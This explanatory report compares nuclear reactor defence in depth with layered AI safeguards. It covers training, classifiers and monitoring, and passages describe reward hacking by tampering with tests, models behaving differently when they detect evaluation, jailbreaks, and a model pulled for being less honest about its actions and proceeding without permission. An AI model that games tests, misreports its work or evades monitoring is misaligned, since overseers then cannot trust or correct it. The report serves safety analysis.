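# The five levels of nuclear reactor safety compared with safeguard layers for frontier AI

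## What are the hazards that a reactor and a frontier AI system present?

Defence in depth means protecting people from a hazard with successive layers, so that if one layer fails, the next can catch the failure. Reactor safety is based on this principle. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets nuclear safety standards, sorts a nuclear plant's protections into five levels, from preventing abnormal operation to protecting the public after a radioactive release. Companies that build the most capable AI systems now use the same term for their own safeguards. How much reassurance the shared term deserves depends first on the hazard the layers must contain, and a reactor and an AI model are very different kinds of hazard.

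### Inside a reactor

A nuclear power reactor produces heat by splitting atoms. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of those neutrons split other nuclei, creating a chain reaction. When the reactor runs at steady power, each split causes, on average, exactly one more. Physicists call this state criticality, and it is the normal condition of a working reactor. The power rises if the average goes above one, and the reaction dies away if it falls below. Operators and automatic systems adjust the reaction with control rods, which absorb neutrons, and in many water-cooled reactors also with boron in the cooling water, which absorbs them too.

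As a reactor runs, nuclei in its fuel split into lighter ones called fission products, which build up in the fuel. Most are radioactive, and some, such as certain forms of iodine and caesium, travel easily through the air and into food. The harm an accident does to the public depends mainly on how much of this material escapes. The fuel in a commercial reactor cannot explode like a bomb because it contains too little uranium-235.

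Fission products also give off heat as they decay. Inserting the control rods ends the chain reaction within seconds but does not stop this decay heat, which starts at a small fraction of the reactor's full power and fades over days, months and years. In a large reactor, even that small fraction is a lot of heat, and if cooling stops, it can boil away the water around the fuel and then melt the fuel.

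*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by the IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety, is the standard account of how a plant deals with these hazards. The group supplemented it for small modular reactors in 2024 with *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*. The 1996 report names three fundamental safety functions: controlling the power, cooling the fuel and confining the radioactive material. Controlling the power means keeping the chain reaction in balance and being able to stop it. Cooling has to continue long after the chain reaction has stopped, so most plants need pumps, water and electricity when they are no longer generating electricity themselves. Confining the material means keeping the fission products away from workers, the public and the environment, whatever else has gone wrong.

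For confinement a plant relies on physical barriers, one inside another. A water-cooled reactor at power typically has four:

- the fuel matrix, meaning the solid ceramic pellets of uranium oxide, which hold most fission products where they form;
- the fuel cladding, the sealed metal tubes around the pellets, which trap the gases that escape from them;
- the boundary of the reactor coolant system, that is, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water;
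- the containment, a leak-tight structure around the whole, strong enough to withstand pressure from inside.

Overheating by itself can breach all four barriers in turn. The cladding bursts, the pellets melt, the molten fuel attacks the steel vessel, and steam and burning hydrogen push against the containment. The IAEA's advisers therefore warn that multiple barriers alone cannot give the necessary assurance of safety, because the barriers themselves need protection. The levels of defence provide that protection. A plant also does not always have all four barriers in place. During a refuelling shutdown, for example, workers open the reactor vessel, and the advisers ask for special attention whenever a barrier is open.

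The number and strength of the lines of defence a plant needs depend on the hazard. The advisers want designers to consider the amount and type of radioactive material in the plant, how readily it could disperse, and which nuclear, chemical or thermal reactions could occur and how quickly. Engineers can measure or calculate most of these before construction.

### Inside a frontier AI system

A current AI model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes far more from training on data than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts an enormous number of numerical values, called weights, until the network does well at tasks such as continuing a text. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses a common definition of "frontier AI" from earlier work by Anderljung and colleagues.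 It covers highly capable foundation models (general models that developers can adapt to many uses) whose abilities could be dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. Because the definition depends on what a model could do, a model can meet it without having harmed anyone.

A model's weights are a computer file, and a copy works as well as the original. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. If it keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, it can screen what users ask for and withdraw the model later. If it publishes the weights, or a thief takes them, it can do neither for the copies that others hold. Stolen fissile material cannot be copied like this. Hatz, drawing on a study of computing hardware by Sastry and colleagues, notes that the spread of a model through released weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

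After its first round of training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore add alignment training, which is meant to make the model tend to do what they intend. They show it examples of good answers, or reward the answers that raters prefer, until it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. This changes the model's tendencies, but much of what it learned earlier, including knowledge that a criminal could use, stays in the weights.

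On its own, a model only produces output such as text. An agent is a model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, and set to work through a task in many steps without asking a person at each one. An agent can therefore do harm directly, while a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it.

The harm can come about in three ways. The most obvious is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a system to harm others. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) surveyed the evidence in *International AI Safety Report 2026* with help from over 100 experts, under a mandate from the nations that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in the UK. According to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground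 marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs.

An AI system can also cause harm by mistake. It may state an invented fact with confidence (a "hallucination"), write faulty code, or misread an instruction and delete the wrong files. The same press release reports that hallucinations have become less common, but fewer errors per task may not reduce total harm if people give AI systems more tasks.

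The remaining source of harm is a system that pursues aims nobody gave it. A developer can reward what a model does in training but cannot write an aim directly into the weights, and several different aims may earn the same reward. Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever its software passes a set of tests. The agent may learn to write sound software or to tamper with the tests, and as long as both score well, the developer may not know which it has learned. Checking afterwards is also difficult because, according to AAP's press release, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. This does not show that such models have hidden aims, but it does make good behaviour under test weaker evidence of good behaviour later. A reactor valve may also fail after passing an inspection, but it does not work better because it is being inspected.

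Of the three AI hazards, errors most resemble the equipment failures and operator mistakes that reactor designers plan for. Misuse is closest to theft and sabotage, which belong to the branch of the field called nuclear security. The third hazard, an AI system pursuing an aim nobody intended it to have, has no equivalent in a reactor.

A reactor designer's starting questions are also harder to answer for a model. Dangerous capability has no unit of measurement like the becquerel for radioactivity, so developers infer it from tests. How far that capability could spread depends mostly on who holds the weights. An agent can act faster than a person can read what it is doing, and many copies can act together.

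### The idea and its vocabulary

The IAEA's nuclear safety and security glossary defines defence in depth as a "hierarchical deployment of different levels of diverse equipment and procedures". Its purpose is to stop small disturbances from growing into accidents and to keep the physical barriers effective. The agency holds that, when done properly, it ensures that no single fault in equipment, staff or organisation can hurt anyone, and that serious harm would take a very improbable combination of faults. The levels are hierarchical because each acts when the one before it has failed, so a set of precautions that all act at the same point is not yet defence in depth in this sense.

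The same glossary gives a separate definition for nuclear security, where the layers are obstacles that an adversary must overcome or get around. The agency also notes that safety analysts can often base probabilities on the observed or modelled frequency of random events, while likelihoods in security usually depend on human decisions and are very unlikely to be quantifiable. A frontier AI system needs protection both from accidents and from people who search for gaps in its safeguards.

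The historian Thomas Wellock, in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, traces the term "defense in depth" to the First World War, when the French and German armies built deep systems of trenches and strong points to prevent a breakthrough. Its usage has since varied, even in nuclear regulation. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), a study for the Commission, acknowledges that people in the field have not always used or defined the term consistently.

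Layered protection was common in aviation, chemical engineering and computer security well before AI developers adopted it, so their use of the term "defence in depth" does not prove that they had reactors in mind. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded that developers were adopting defence in depth to limit the effect of any one safeguard's failure, with measures in training, deployment and later monitoring. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* explains that a developer may train a model to refuse harmful prompts, filter its inputs and outputs, and track its use after release. The 2026 edition of the report pictures these layers as slices of Swiss cheese, in which the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another. Deliberate borrowing from the nuclear field is easier to find among scholars. Hatz reviewed 43 works that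 draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, but most of her categories concern the early atomic age, international strategy and treaties. Only one category, a fairly recent one, covers domestic safety regulation, and it includes proposals to require developers to demonstrate safety as nuclear operators do.

The word "safeguards" can mislead readers who move between the two fields. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes safeguards as technical measures by which the agency verifies that states do not misuse nuclear facilities or divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. They are checks on governments, not reactor safety equipment. AI developers use the word more broadly, for any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from an AI system. "Safeguard layer" is a less confusing name for such a measure. The broad sense also appears in nuclear writing. Wellock quotes a 1965 letter to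 Congress in which Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that defence in depth provided "multiple safeguards against the occurrence of a serious accident".

The other word, "containment", refers in a reactor to the leak-tight structure around the coolant system, which has strict limits on how much may leak at a specified pressure. The IAEA distinguishes this structure from confinement, the function it performs. It also uses "containment" for the cans, gloveboxes and storage rooms that help inspectors keep track of nuclear material. Writers on AI use the word for running a system where it cannot reach outside networks, data or accounts without permission. "Isolation" describes that measure better because it does not suggest a steel and concrete shell with a tested leak rate.

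Layered protection in a reactor depends on more than the number of layers. The IAEA's advisers put prevention first because a plant is most predictable near its well-known operating conditions. Designers base the safety systems on well-defined postulated accidents, each representing a group of similar events. After an accident, the aim is to reach a safe state that operators can maintain indefinitely, with the chain reaction stopped, the fuel cooled and the radioactive material confined. A failure at one level must not disable the next, and the advisers call the independence of the levels a key element in achieving this. They also rely on having time to respond, since most severe accidents develop slowly enough for staff to diagnose the problem and restore what has failed. Which of these features make layered protection work, and does a frontier AI system have them?

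## How do the IAEA's five levels protect a reactor?

In their 1996 report the IAEA's advisers gave each of the five levels an objective and named the main means of achieving it:

| Level | Objective | Essential means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems; other surveillance |
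| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Engineered safety features; accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe plant conditions, stop an accident from getting worse and limit the consequences of a severe accident | Complementary measures; accident management |
| 5 | Limit the radiological consequences of a significant release | Off-site emergency response |

The "design basis" in Level 3 is the set of accidents that designers postulate and that the plant's safety systems must be able to control. A severe accident goes beyond the design basis and badly damages the reactor core. The first four levels protect the physical barriers around the radioactive material and limit what escapes from them. Level 5 protects people once a significant amount has escaped.

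Levels and barriers are separate ideas. A barrier is a physical part of the plant, such as the fuel cladding, and is always there. A level is a stage in the response to a fault. In *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, engineers at the French electricity company EDF, treat the barriers as running across all the levels and advise designers not to mix the two.

### From three levels to five

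Early reactor designers worked with three levels. The first was conservative design, which left a margin between expected conditions and those in which equipment would fail. The second was control of operation, to catch deviations early. The third was engineered safety features, such as emergency cooling, for a list of postulated accidents. Designers based that list on single starting events, such as a broken pipe, and used general industrial experience to estimate how often each would occur. The scheme had no separate level for an accident that the safety features could not control.

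Such an accident happened in 1979, when part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in the United States. Further research showed that prepared staff usually have time to act before core damage becomes unavoidable, and accident management developed from this finding. Plants also adopted measures against the loss of several systems at once and plans to protect people nearby. The 1986 Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine drew attention to long-lasting contamination, off-site planning and the need for an effective regulator. The advisers described the five-level structure in 1988 and elaborated it in 1996. Much of levels 4 and 5 came from the lessons of accidents that the earlier scheme had not stopped.

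### The levels in turn

Level 1 applies to a plant in normal operation, including planned shutdowns. Its measures cover the choice of site, design, materials, construction, training and maintenance. Engineers build in margins and give operators readable controls and enough time to respond. For a long time, engineers examined shutdown periods less carefully than full-power operation. Later studies found that shutdown can contribute about as much to the estimated frequency of core damage as operation does.

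When Level 1 fails, the plant departs from normal operation, as when a pump stops. Engineers call this an initiating event. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) attributes such events either to precautions that did not work or to a mechanism nobody had considered.

Level 2 deals with disturbances that designers expect to happen during a plant's life. Veneau and colleagues give the example of a control rod that withdraws when it should not. Physics provides some of the protection, since a stable core resists changes in power and a large mass of water and metal heats up slowly. Automatic systems may also reduce the power or open a relief valve before the plant reaches the limits at which stronger protection starts. Inspections and periodic tests belong to Level 2 too, because they reveal worn equipment before it affects safety. The aim is to return the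 plant to normal operation as soon as possible, and Level 2 has failed if the disturbance grows into an accident.

Level 3 deals with accidents that the plant's designers have planned for. A typical one is a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the water that cools the core escapes. Others begin with a broken steam line or a slow, unintended dilution of the boron that absorbs neutrons. Designers group similar accidents and plan for the one in each group that would put the heaviest load on the equipment. The reactor protection system starts the safety systems, and operators follow written accident procedures. Together, the systems and operators must prevent core damage and keep radioactive material inside the containment.

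Much of this equipment stands idle until an accident, and then it has to work. The IAEA's advisers list the design rules that make it reliable:

- **Redundancy:** the plant has more pumps, valves or power supplies than the task needs, so that it can lose one.
- **Separation:** distance or strong walls keep a single fire or flood from reaching all of them.
- **Diversity:** different kinds of equipment can do the same job, so that one design or maintenance error does not disable them all.
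- **Automation:** the systems start without a human decision, at least in the first phase of an accident.
- **Testability:** staff can obtain clear evidence that a system is available and performs as it should.
- **Qualification:** manufacturers or operators prove that the equipment works in the conditions an accident would create.

Redundancy alone protects mainly against chance failures. A single flood can disable two identical pumps in the same room. Separation, which means putting them in different rooms, deals with that problem, but the pumps can still have the same manufacturing defect. Diversity, such as using pumps from different manufacturers, deals with shared defects. Separation and diversity are both defences against common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several protections at once.

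Level 3 has failed when the accident goes beyond what the safety systems can control. This may happen because every redundant line of a safety system fails or because of an extremely unlikely event, such as a severe flood. At Level 4, the staff try to keep the chain reaction stopped, restore cooling and protect the containment. They may use any equipment that still works, even if it was meant for another purpose, and any available source of fresh water. Some plants also have special hardware for this stage, such as filtered vents that relieve pressure in the containment while holding back radioactive material. Some boiling water reactors also have an inert gas in the containment to prevent hydrogen from burning.

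Level 4 depends more on people than Level 3 does because nobody can write exact instructions for every severe accident. The IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999) describes Level 4 procedures as less prescriptive than ordinary emergency procedures and warns that countermeasures become less certain as an accident grows more severe. It also says that designers may not use accident management to excuse weaknesses at earlier levels.

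Level 5 begins if a significant amount of radioactive material escapes despite these measures. Public authorities may tell people to stay indoors or leave the area, hand out protective medicines, and restrict food and farm produce. The operator advises them and supplies information about the plant, but does not fully control the response. Authorities and operators must therefore prepare their plans before the reactor starts up and rehearse them regularly. If Level 5 fails, people receive radiation doses that a better response would have prevented, and no further level can correct the failure.

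An event can skip levels. A ruptured pipe takes the plant straight to Level 3, as Veneau and colleagues point out. Designers do not provide later levels to control a sudden rupture of the reactor vessel, so they rely on Level 1 and make it much stronger through carefully chosen materials, large margins and repeated inspection. In Britain, this approach is called "incredibility of failure".

### Why prevention comes first

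Equipment generally works less well the further a plant moves from normal conditions, so preventing a disturbance is usually more effective than responding to one. Prevention also protects the owner's investment, since a damaged reactor produces no electricity. The IAEA's advisers consider steady operation, with little or no need for the safety systems, the most important sign that defence in depth is working.

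The levels also differ in strength, and a plant that has reached Level 4 has already lost most of its protection. Veneau and colleagues give a typical failure probability of less than one in 1,000 for Levels 2 and 3. For Level 4 they cite a much weaker objective, that no more than about one core melt in ten should lead to a large release.

Multiplying such numbers shows what the levels can achieve together. Suppose that a certain pipe breaks once in 100 years, that Level 3 fails once in 1,000 such accidents, and that Level 4 fails once in ten core melts. The expected frequency of core damage from this cause is then:

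1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000 per year

The frequency of a large release is ten times lower, or one in a million per year. These figures match the limits that the IAEA's advisers set in 1996 as targets for future plants, for all causes combined.

Nobody could confirm such figures just by watching reactors run, because the world had accumulated only about 8,700 reactor-years of operation by 1999. With several independent levels, each needs only moderate reliability, which engineers can check against experience. If there are fewer levels, or if they depend on one another, each must be far more reliable, and evidence of that reliability is much harder to collect. The multiplication above is valid only if the failure probability for each later level is calculated given what went wrong at the earlier ones.

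Some influences are hard to include in such a calculation. The advisers mention software reliability, failures with a common cause, some kinds of human error and the way an organisation works. They therefore ask designers to limit these influences through the design, and name three prerequisites that apply at every level.

The first prerequisite is conservatism. Designers assume heavier loads and less favourable conditions than they expect, then add a margin. This applies most fully to Levels 1 to 3. Realistic estimates become more important at Levels 4 and 5, because staff handling a severe accident need to know what is likely to happen next. The second prerequisite is quality assurance, which checks that the design is sound, that the builders have followed it and that the operators maintain the plant as intended.

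The third is safety culture, meaning the attitudes and habits that give safety problems the priority they deserve. In a good safety culture, workers report their own mistakes, and when they doubt a procedure, they stop and return the plant to a safe and stable condition. Because every level relies on the same organisation, a poor culture can weaken all of them at once.

### Three Mile Island, level by level

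Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurized water reactor. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water called feedwater. The steam drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer controls the pressure in the circuit that cools the core.

The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* dates the accident's first failure to about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. An electrical or mechanical fault stopped the main feedwater pumps, so the steam generators could no longer remove heat properly. This was a failure of Level 1. An earlier Level 1 failure had gone unnoticed. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, staff had tested a backup system a few days before and had not correctly reset an isolation valve afterwards.

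The Level 2 systems worked at first. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened to relieve the rising pressure. According to the Online Ethics Center, the control rods dropped nine seconds into the accident. (The 1996 table lists protection systems under Level 2, but a later European table places the reactor protection system under Level 3, so the shutdown could count as either.) The chain reaction had stopped, but the fuel still produced decay heat and needed cooling.

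The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds but stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. A light in the control room showed that the power used to open the valve was off. Operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, so they did not know that the plant was having a loss-of-coolant accident. The IAEA's advisers count power-operated relief valves as Level 2 equipment. Level 2 had now failed in both of its tasks, because the valve did not control the disturbance and the instruments did not reveal the fault.

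Level 3 exists to control accidents such as loss of coolant. The plant had three emergency feedwater pumps for redundancy, and all three started, but closed valves blocked their lines. A maintenance tag covered one of the warning lights, and the operator did not notice the other.

Emergency cooling water was also flowing into the circuit around the core. The equipment worked, but the staff cut back the flow because they feared that the pressurizer would fill up completely. Their instruments showed plenty of water in the pressurizer, and they assumed that the core was covered too. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The water level fell, and level 3 failed when the exposed core overheated and partly melted.

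Three Mile Island Alert argues that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had closed a backup valve or left the high-pressure injection pumps running. The operators therefore had the equipment to stop the accident, but did not use it properly because they misunderstood the state of the plant. The IAEA's advisers call this an error of commission, meaning a wrong action rather than a forgotten one, and warn that such errors can easily trigger common-cause failures.

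Level 4 was not yet a developed part of the scheme, so staff had to improvise much of the response. Steam and hydrogen in the reactor hindered their attempts to restart cooling, and gas passed into the containment building, but they eventually brought the core under control. The containment held, although it was designed for less severe accidents than a core melt. Sixteen months later, the building still held about 43,000 curies of krypton, a radioactive gas, which clean-up crews then deliberately vented. The accident had gone too far for Level 4 to save the core, but the level's other aim, limiting the release, was met.

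The Level 5 response began late and uncertainly. Officials did not publicly declare an emergency until 2 hours and 50 minutes into the accident, according to IChemE. Two days later the state's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Little radiation reached the public. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received on average about 1 millirem above the natural background, compared with about 6 millirem from a chest X-ray. The highest possible dose at the site boundary was below 100 millirem. Three Mile Island is therefore good evidence for the value of a strong containment, but it provides little evidence of how well the off-site response would have coped with a large release.

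The reforms that followed covered all five levels. The NRC strengthened its requirements for training, control-room instruments, and equipment such as relief valves and emergency feedwater systems. It placed at least two resident inspectors at each plant and required operators to report significant events immediately. Operators now hold several emergency drills a year, and state and local agencies also take part in drills.

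Many plants also switched to symptom-based accident procedures. Under the older procedures, operators had to identify the accident before they knew which steps to follow, so a crew that identified it wrongly got no useful guidance. Symptom-based procedures start from what operators can measure, such as falling pressure or rising temperature, and give steps for restoring the missing safety function whatever the cause.

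### Revisions since 2011

In March 2011 a tsunami at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant disabled protections at several levels at once. The experts who reviewed the accident kept the five levels, but the IAEA and European regulators paid more attention to events beyond the traditional design basis, which the IAEA calls design extension conditions. These include credible combinations of failures, natural events more severe than those in the design basis, and accidents in which the core melts. Designers analyse them with realistic assumptions, but use deliberately pessimistic ones for design basis accidents.

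Level 4 differs most between older and newer reactors. At older plants, accident management largely meant making the best use of equipment already there. Designers of new reactors have to consider multiple failures and core melt from the beginning, and provide features to deal with them. As a result, "beyond design basis" covers fewer accidents at a new reactor than at an old one.

Regulators disagree about where to put an accident with multiple failures in which the core has not melted. The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) places it in Level 3 and divides that level in two. The IAEA's 2024 guidance shows this count beside another, which puts the same accident in Level 4:

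| Plant condition | WENRA's count | The other count |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis accident | Level 3a | Level 3 |
| Multiple failures, core not melted | Level 3b | Level 4 |
| Core melt | Level 4 | Level 4 |

WENRA draws the line at core melt because, as Veneau and colleagues explain, the physics changes at that point. Until then, the objective is to keep the core from melting, whether one system or several have failed. WENRA considered a separate level for multiple failures and decided against it. In the other count, the dividing line is the edge of the design basis, so all design extension conditions fall in the same level.

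The choice affects which systems must be independent of one another, but not what happens in the reactor. Veneau and colleagues think designers can use either count, but object to requiring both at once because the demands for independence are already hard to meet. They work for a company that builds and runs reactors, so they have an interest in avoiding extra requirements. In its guidance, the IAEA asks for independence as far as reasonably practicable, particularly between Levels 3 and 4.

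National regulators therefore do not all mean the same thing by "Level 4", and the 1996 report already allowed for details to vary by country and plant. A claim that a reactor "has Level 4" is hard to interpret unless the speaker names the accidents it covers.

The revised standards also treat some accidents as too serious to leave to the later levels. For an accident sequence that would cause a large release of radioactive material, or a release too early for authorities to protect the public, designers must aim at "practical elimination". They must show that the sequence is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. A sequence that meets the second condition still carries a small risk.

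Small modular reactors raise a different difficulty because some do not resemble the plants for which the IAEA's advisers wrote the five levels. These reactors produce less power than a conventional unit, and an owner may install several on one site. INSAG-28, the advisers' 2024 supplement, notes that they contain less radioactive material and rely more on passive safety features, for example to remove heat after shutdown. Passive systems tend to fail more gradually than pumps and other active equipment. Some designers claim that core damage and large early releases would be about ten times less frequent than the 1996 targets. INSAG-28 advises caution because such small probabilities are difficult to validate.

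Several small reactors on one site may also share a control room or a pool of water, and one earthquake may strike them all. If a regulator has set the limits on radioactive release for a single reactor, several failing at once could exceed them. The advisers therefore want designers to analyse the hazard of the whole site.

The supplement keeps all five levels but allows a graded approach, in which larger hazards call for stricter measures. Level 4 needs the most rethinking because it is usually defined in terms of core melt, which has no clear meaning in some designs. The designer must then justify leaving core melt out and define Level 4 another way. The advisers do not accept this as a reason to drop the level, and they admit that practical guidance for assessing such designs is lacking.

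They are firmer about Level 5. A better reactor may need a smaller emergency zone and simpler plans, but Level 5 protects society and does not depend directly on the plant's design. It also protects against errors in the analysis of the earlier levels. This matters especially for small reactors that would heat nearby cities, because their designers want permission to build close to large populations and the local heating companies may have no nuclear expertise.

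## Which AI safeguards correspond to each of the five levels?

Reactor designers can assign a safety measure to one of the five levels according to what must already have gone wrong before it acts. Most AI safeguards can be sorted the same way, though AI developers group them differently. The matching below is this report's own and is based on what each safeguard does and when it acts, since reactors and AI systems have almost no equipment in common. The IAEA gives each level an objective as well as a means, so a different means can serve the same level.

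Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to apply defence in depth to AI in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. They adapted their definition of the term from the US nuclear regulator's and included an appendix on the reactor levels, but they took their frameworks for AI from computer security, which they considered an especially rich source. These frameworks group measures by function, by stage of a model's development, or by attackers' methods, and none groups them mainly by what has already failed.

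### The developers' schemes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a voluntary policy for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It calls for stronger protection when an AI system crosses one of four thresholds:

- it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon;
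- it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones;
- people rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe;
- it can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields, including AI itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic describes both its own plan and stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to take alone.

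The policy also refers to existing safeguards called the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. Anthropic (2026) keeps its October 2024 plan for them on a web page about the policy. In that plan, four layers guard against misuse: controls on who gets which kind of access, real-time filters, slower monitoring of the model's answers, and a rapid response to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. Separate security controls protect the model's weights from theft.

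OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two tiers of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach.

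In September 2026 OpenAI added guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally amounting to a safety case, before they continue any such run of a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, during training. It treats full safety cases as a goal, and admits that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

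According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines rely on alignment training, isolation and monitoring, and do not cover the use of a finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers every stage from training to public release. Its four layers are alignment, sandboxing (isolation in a restricted computing environment), safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring.

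Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which covers AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, proposes two lines of defence against a model with unintended aims. First, the developer tries to build a model that behaves as intended, through better supervision and training. If the model is still misaligned, monitoring and access control should limit the harm. This is close to the IAEA's reasoning, because the second line is there in case the first fails.

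The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses developers' own safeguards and also how society can absorb the harm those safeguards fail to prevent, for example with stronger critical infrastructure and tools that detect AI-generated content.

### Capability tiers are not levels of defence

Despite the similar names, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and OpenAI's tiers grade how much harm a model could do, while the IAEA's levels are stages in the response after something has gone wrong. A model in OpenAI's Critical tier may always behave as intended and never need more than Level 1, while a much weaker model may delete a customer's files and need a Level 4 response.

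The nuclear counterpart of a tier is the graded approach. Regulators require more of a large power reactor than of a small research reactor, but the levels are in the same order for both.

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, which grade laboratories by the danger of the microbes they handle. At first "ASL" could refer to a model or to its safeguards, but since October 2024 it has meant only the safeguards. The current policy uses it only for safeguards on existing models. For future models, Anthropic found a fixed list of controls too rigid and prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. It also concluded in 2025 that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels.

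Tiers and levels work together when a higher tier leads a developer to strengthen a level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI requires close monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its model Sol. On 7 August 2026 it determined that a newer model, Astra, might have critical abilities in cyberattacks, and it then extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The higher tier made Level 2 stricter without adding a new level of defence.

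### Level 1: preventing harmful behaviour

The IAEA's advisers begin their list of Level 1 measures with a clear definition of normal and abnormal operating conditions. AI developers define normal behaviour mostly in words. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its models should behave, and its usage policy tells customers what they may not do. These texts can guide training, but no instrument measures compliance with them.

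The earliest preventive measure is data filtering. Before training, the developer removes dangerous material from the data, such as instructions for making a pathogen more infectious. Software can score each document for danger, and the developer discards those above a chosen score. In principle, filtering protects better than a refusal, since a user cannot extract knowledge that the model never had. But a capable model may work out the missing facts from ordinary science, and an agent with a web browser may look them up. A strict filter also removes material that doctors and biologists need.

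Developers can also screen the tasks used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that AI agents and human reviewers check these datasets to avoid reinforcing "reward hacks", which are unintended shortcuts to a high score, such as tampering with tests.

Alignment training, which OpenAI calls the first line of defence, then shapes what the model tends to do. The Indian Express reports that, under the guidelines, developers should adjust their graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment and should hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If graders rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, a model might learn to write it while continuing to cheat, and Level 2 monitors would lose some of their best evidence.

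Before release, developers test both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Tests of its abilities must be thorough, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic methods, such as letting the model try many times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic plans to study a model's tendencies by combining red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, with interpretability, the study of what happens inside the network. OpenAI's guidelines add a check on whether the model recognises that it is being tested, with limits beyond which the developer should not proceed.

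Such tests can stop a model's release. The newsletter thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI cancelled the release, much as an operator would not start up a plant that had failed its commissioning tests.

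Frontier AI has few equivalents to the safety margins in reactor design. In its first policy, Anthropic asked evaluators for a sixfold buffer, measured in the scale of training, between a model that passed its tests and one that might be dangerous. It dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict with confidence how large the buffer should be.

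### Level 2: detecting and correcting a deviation

A classifier is a separate model that a developer trains to recognise harmful content. An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the answer. In Anthropic's design, the output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word) that the main model writes, so it can react before the answer is complete and the user hardly has to wait.

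Other classifiers check answers afterwards. The user isn't waiting for them, so they can take longer and use more computing power. In one version of the design, a small model that is inexpensive to run scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Anthropic updates the fast classifiers using these findings, results from red-teaming, and results from bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses.

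Some people, such as safety testers, need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic planned to adjust the safeguards for these partners after checking how trustworthy they were and how useful their work was, with the checks making up for weaker filtering.

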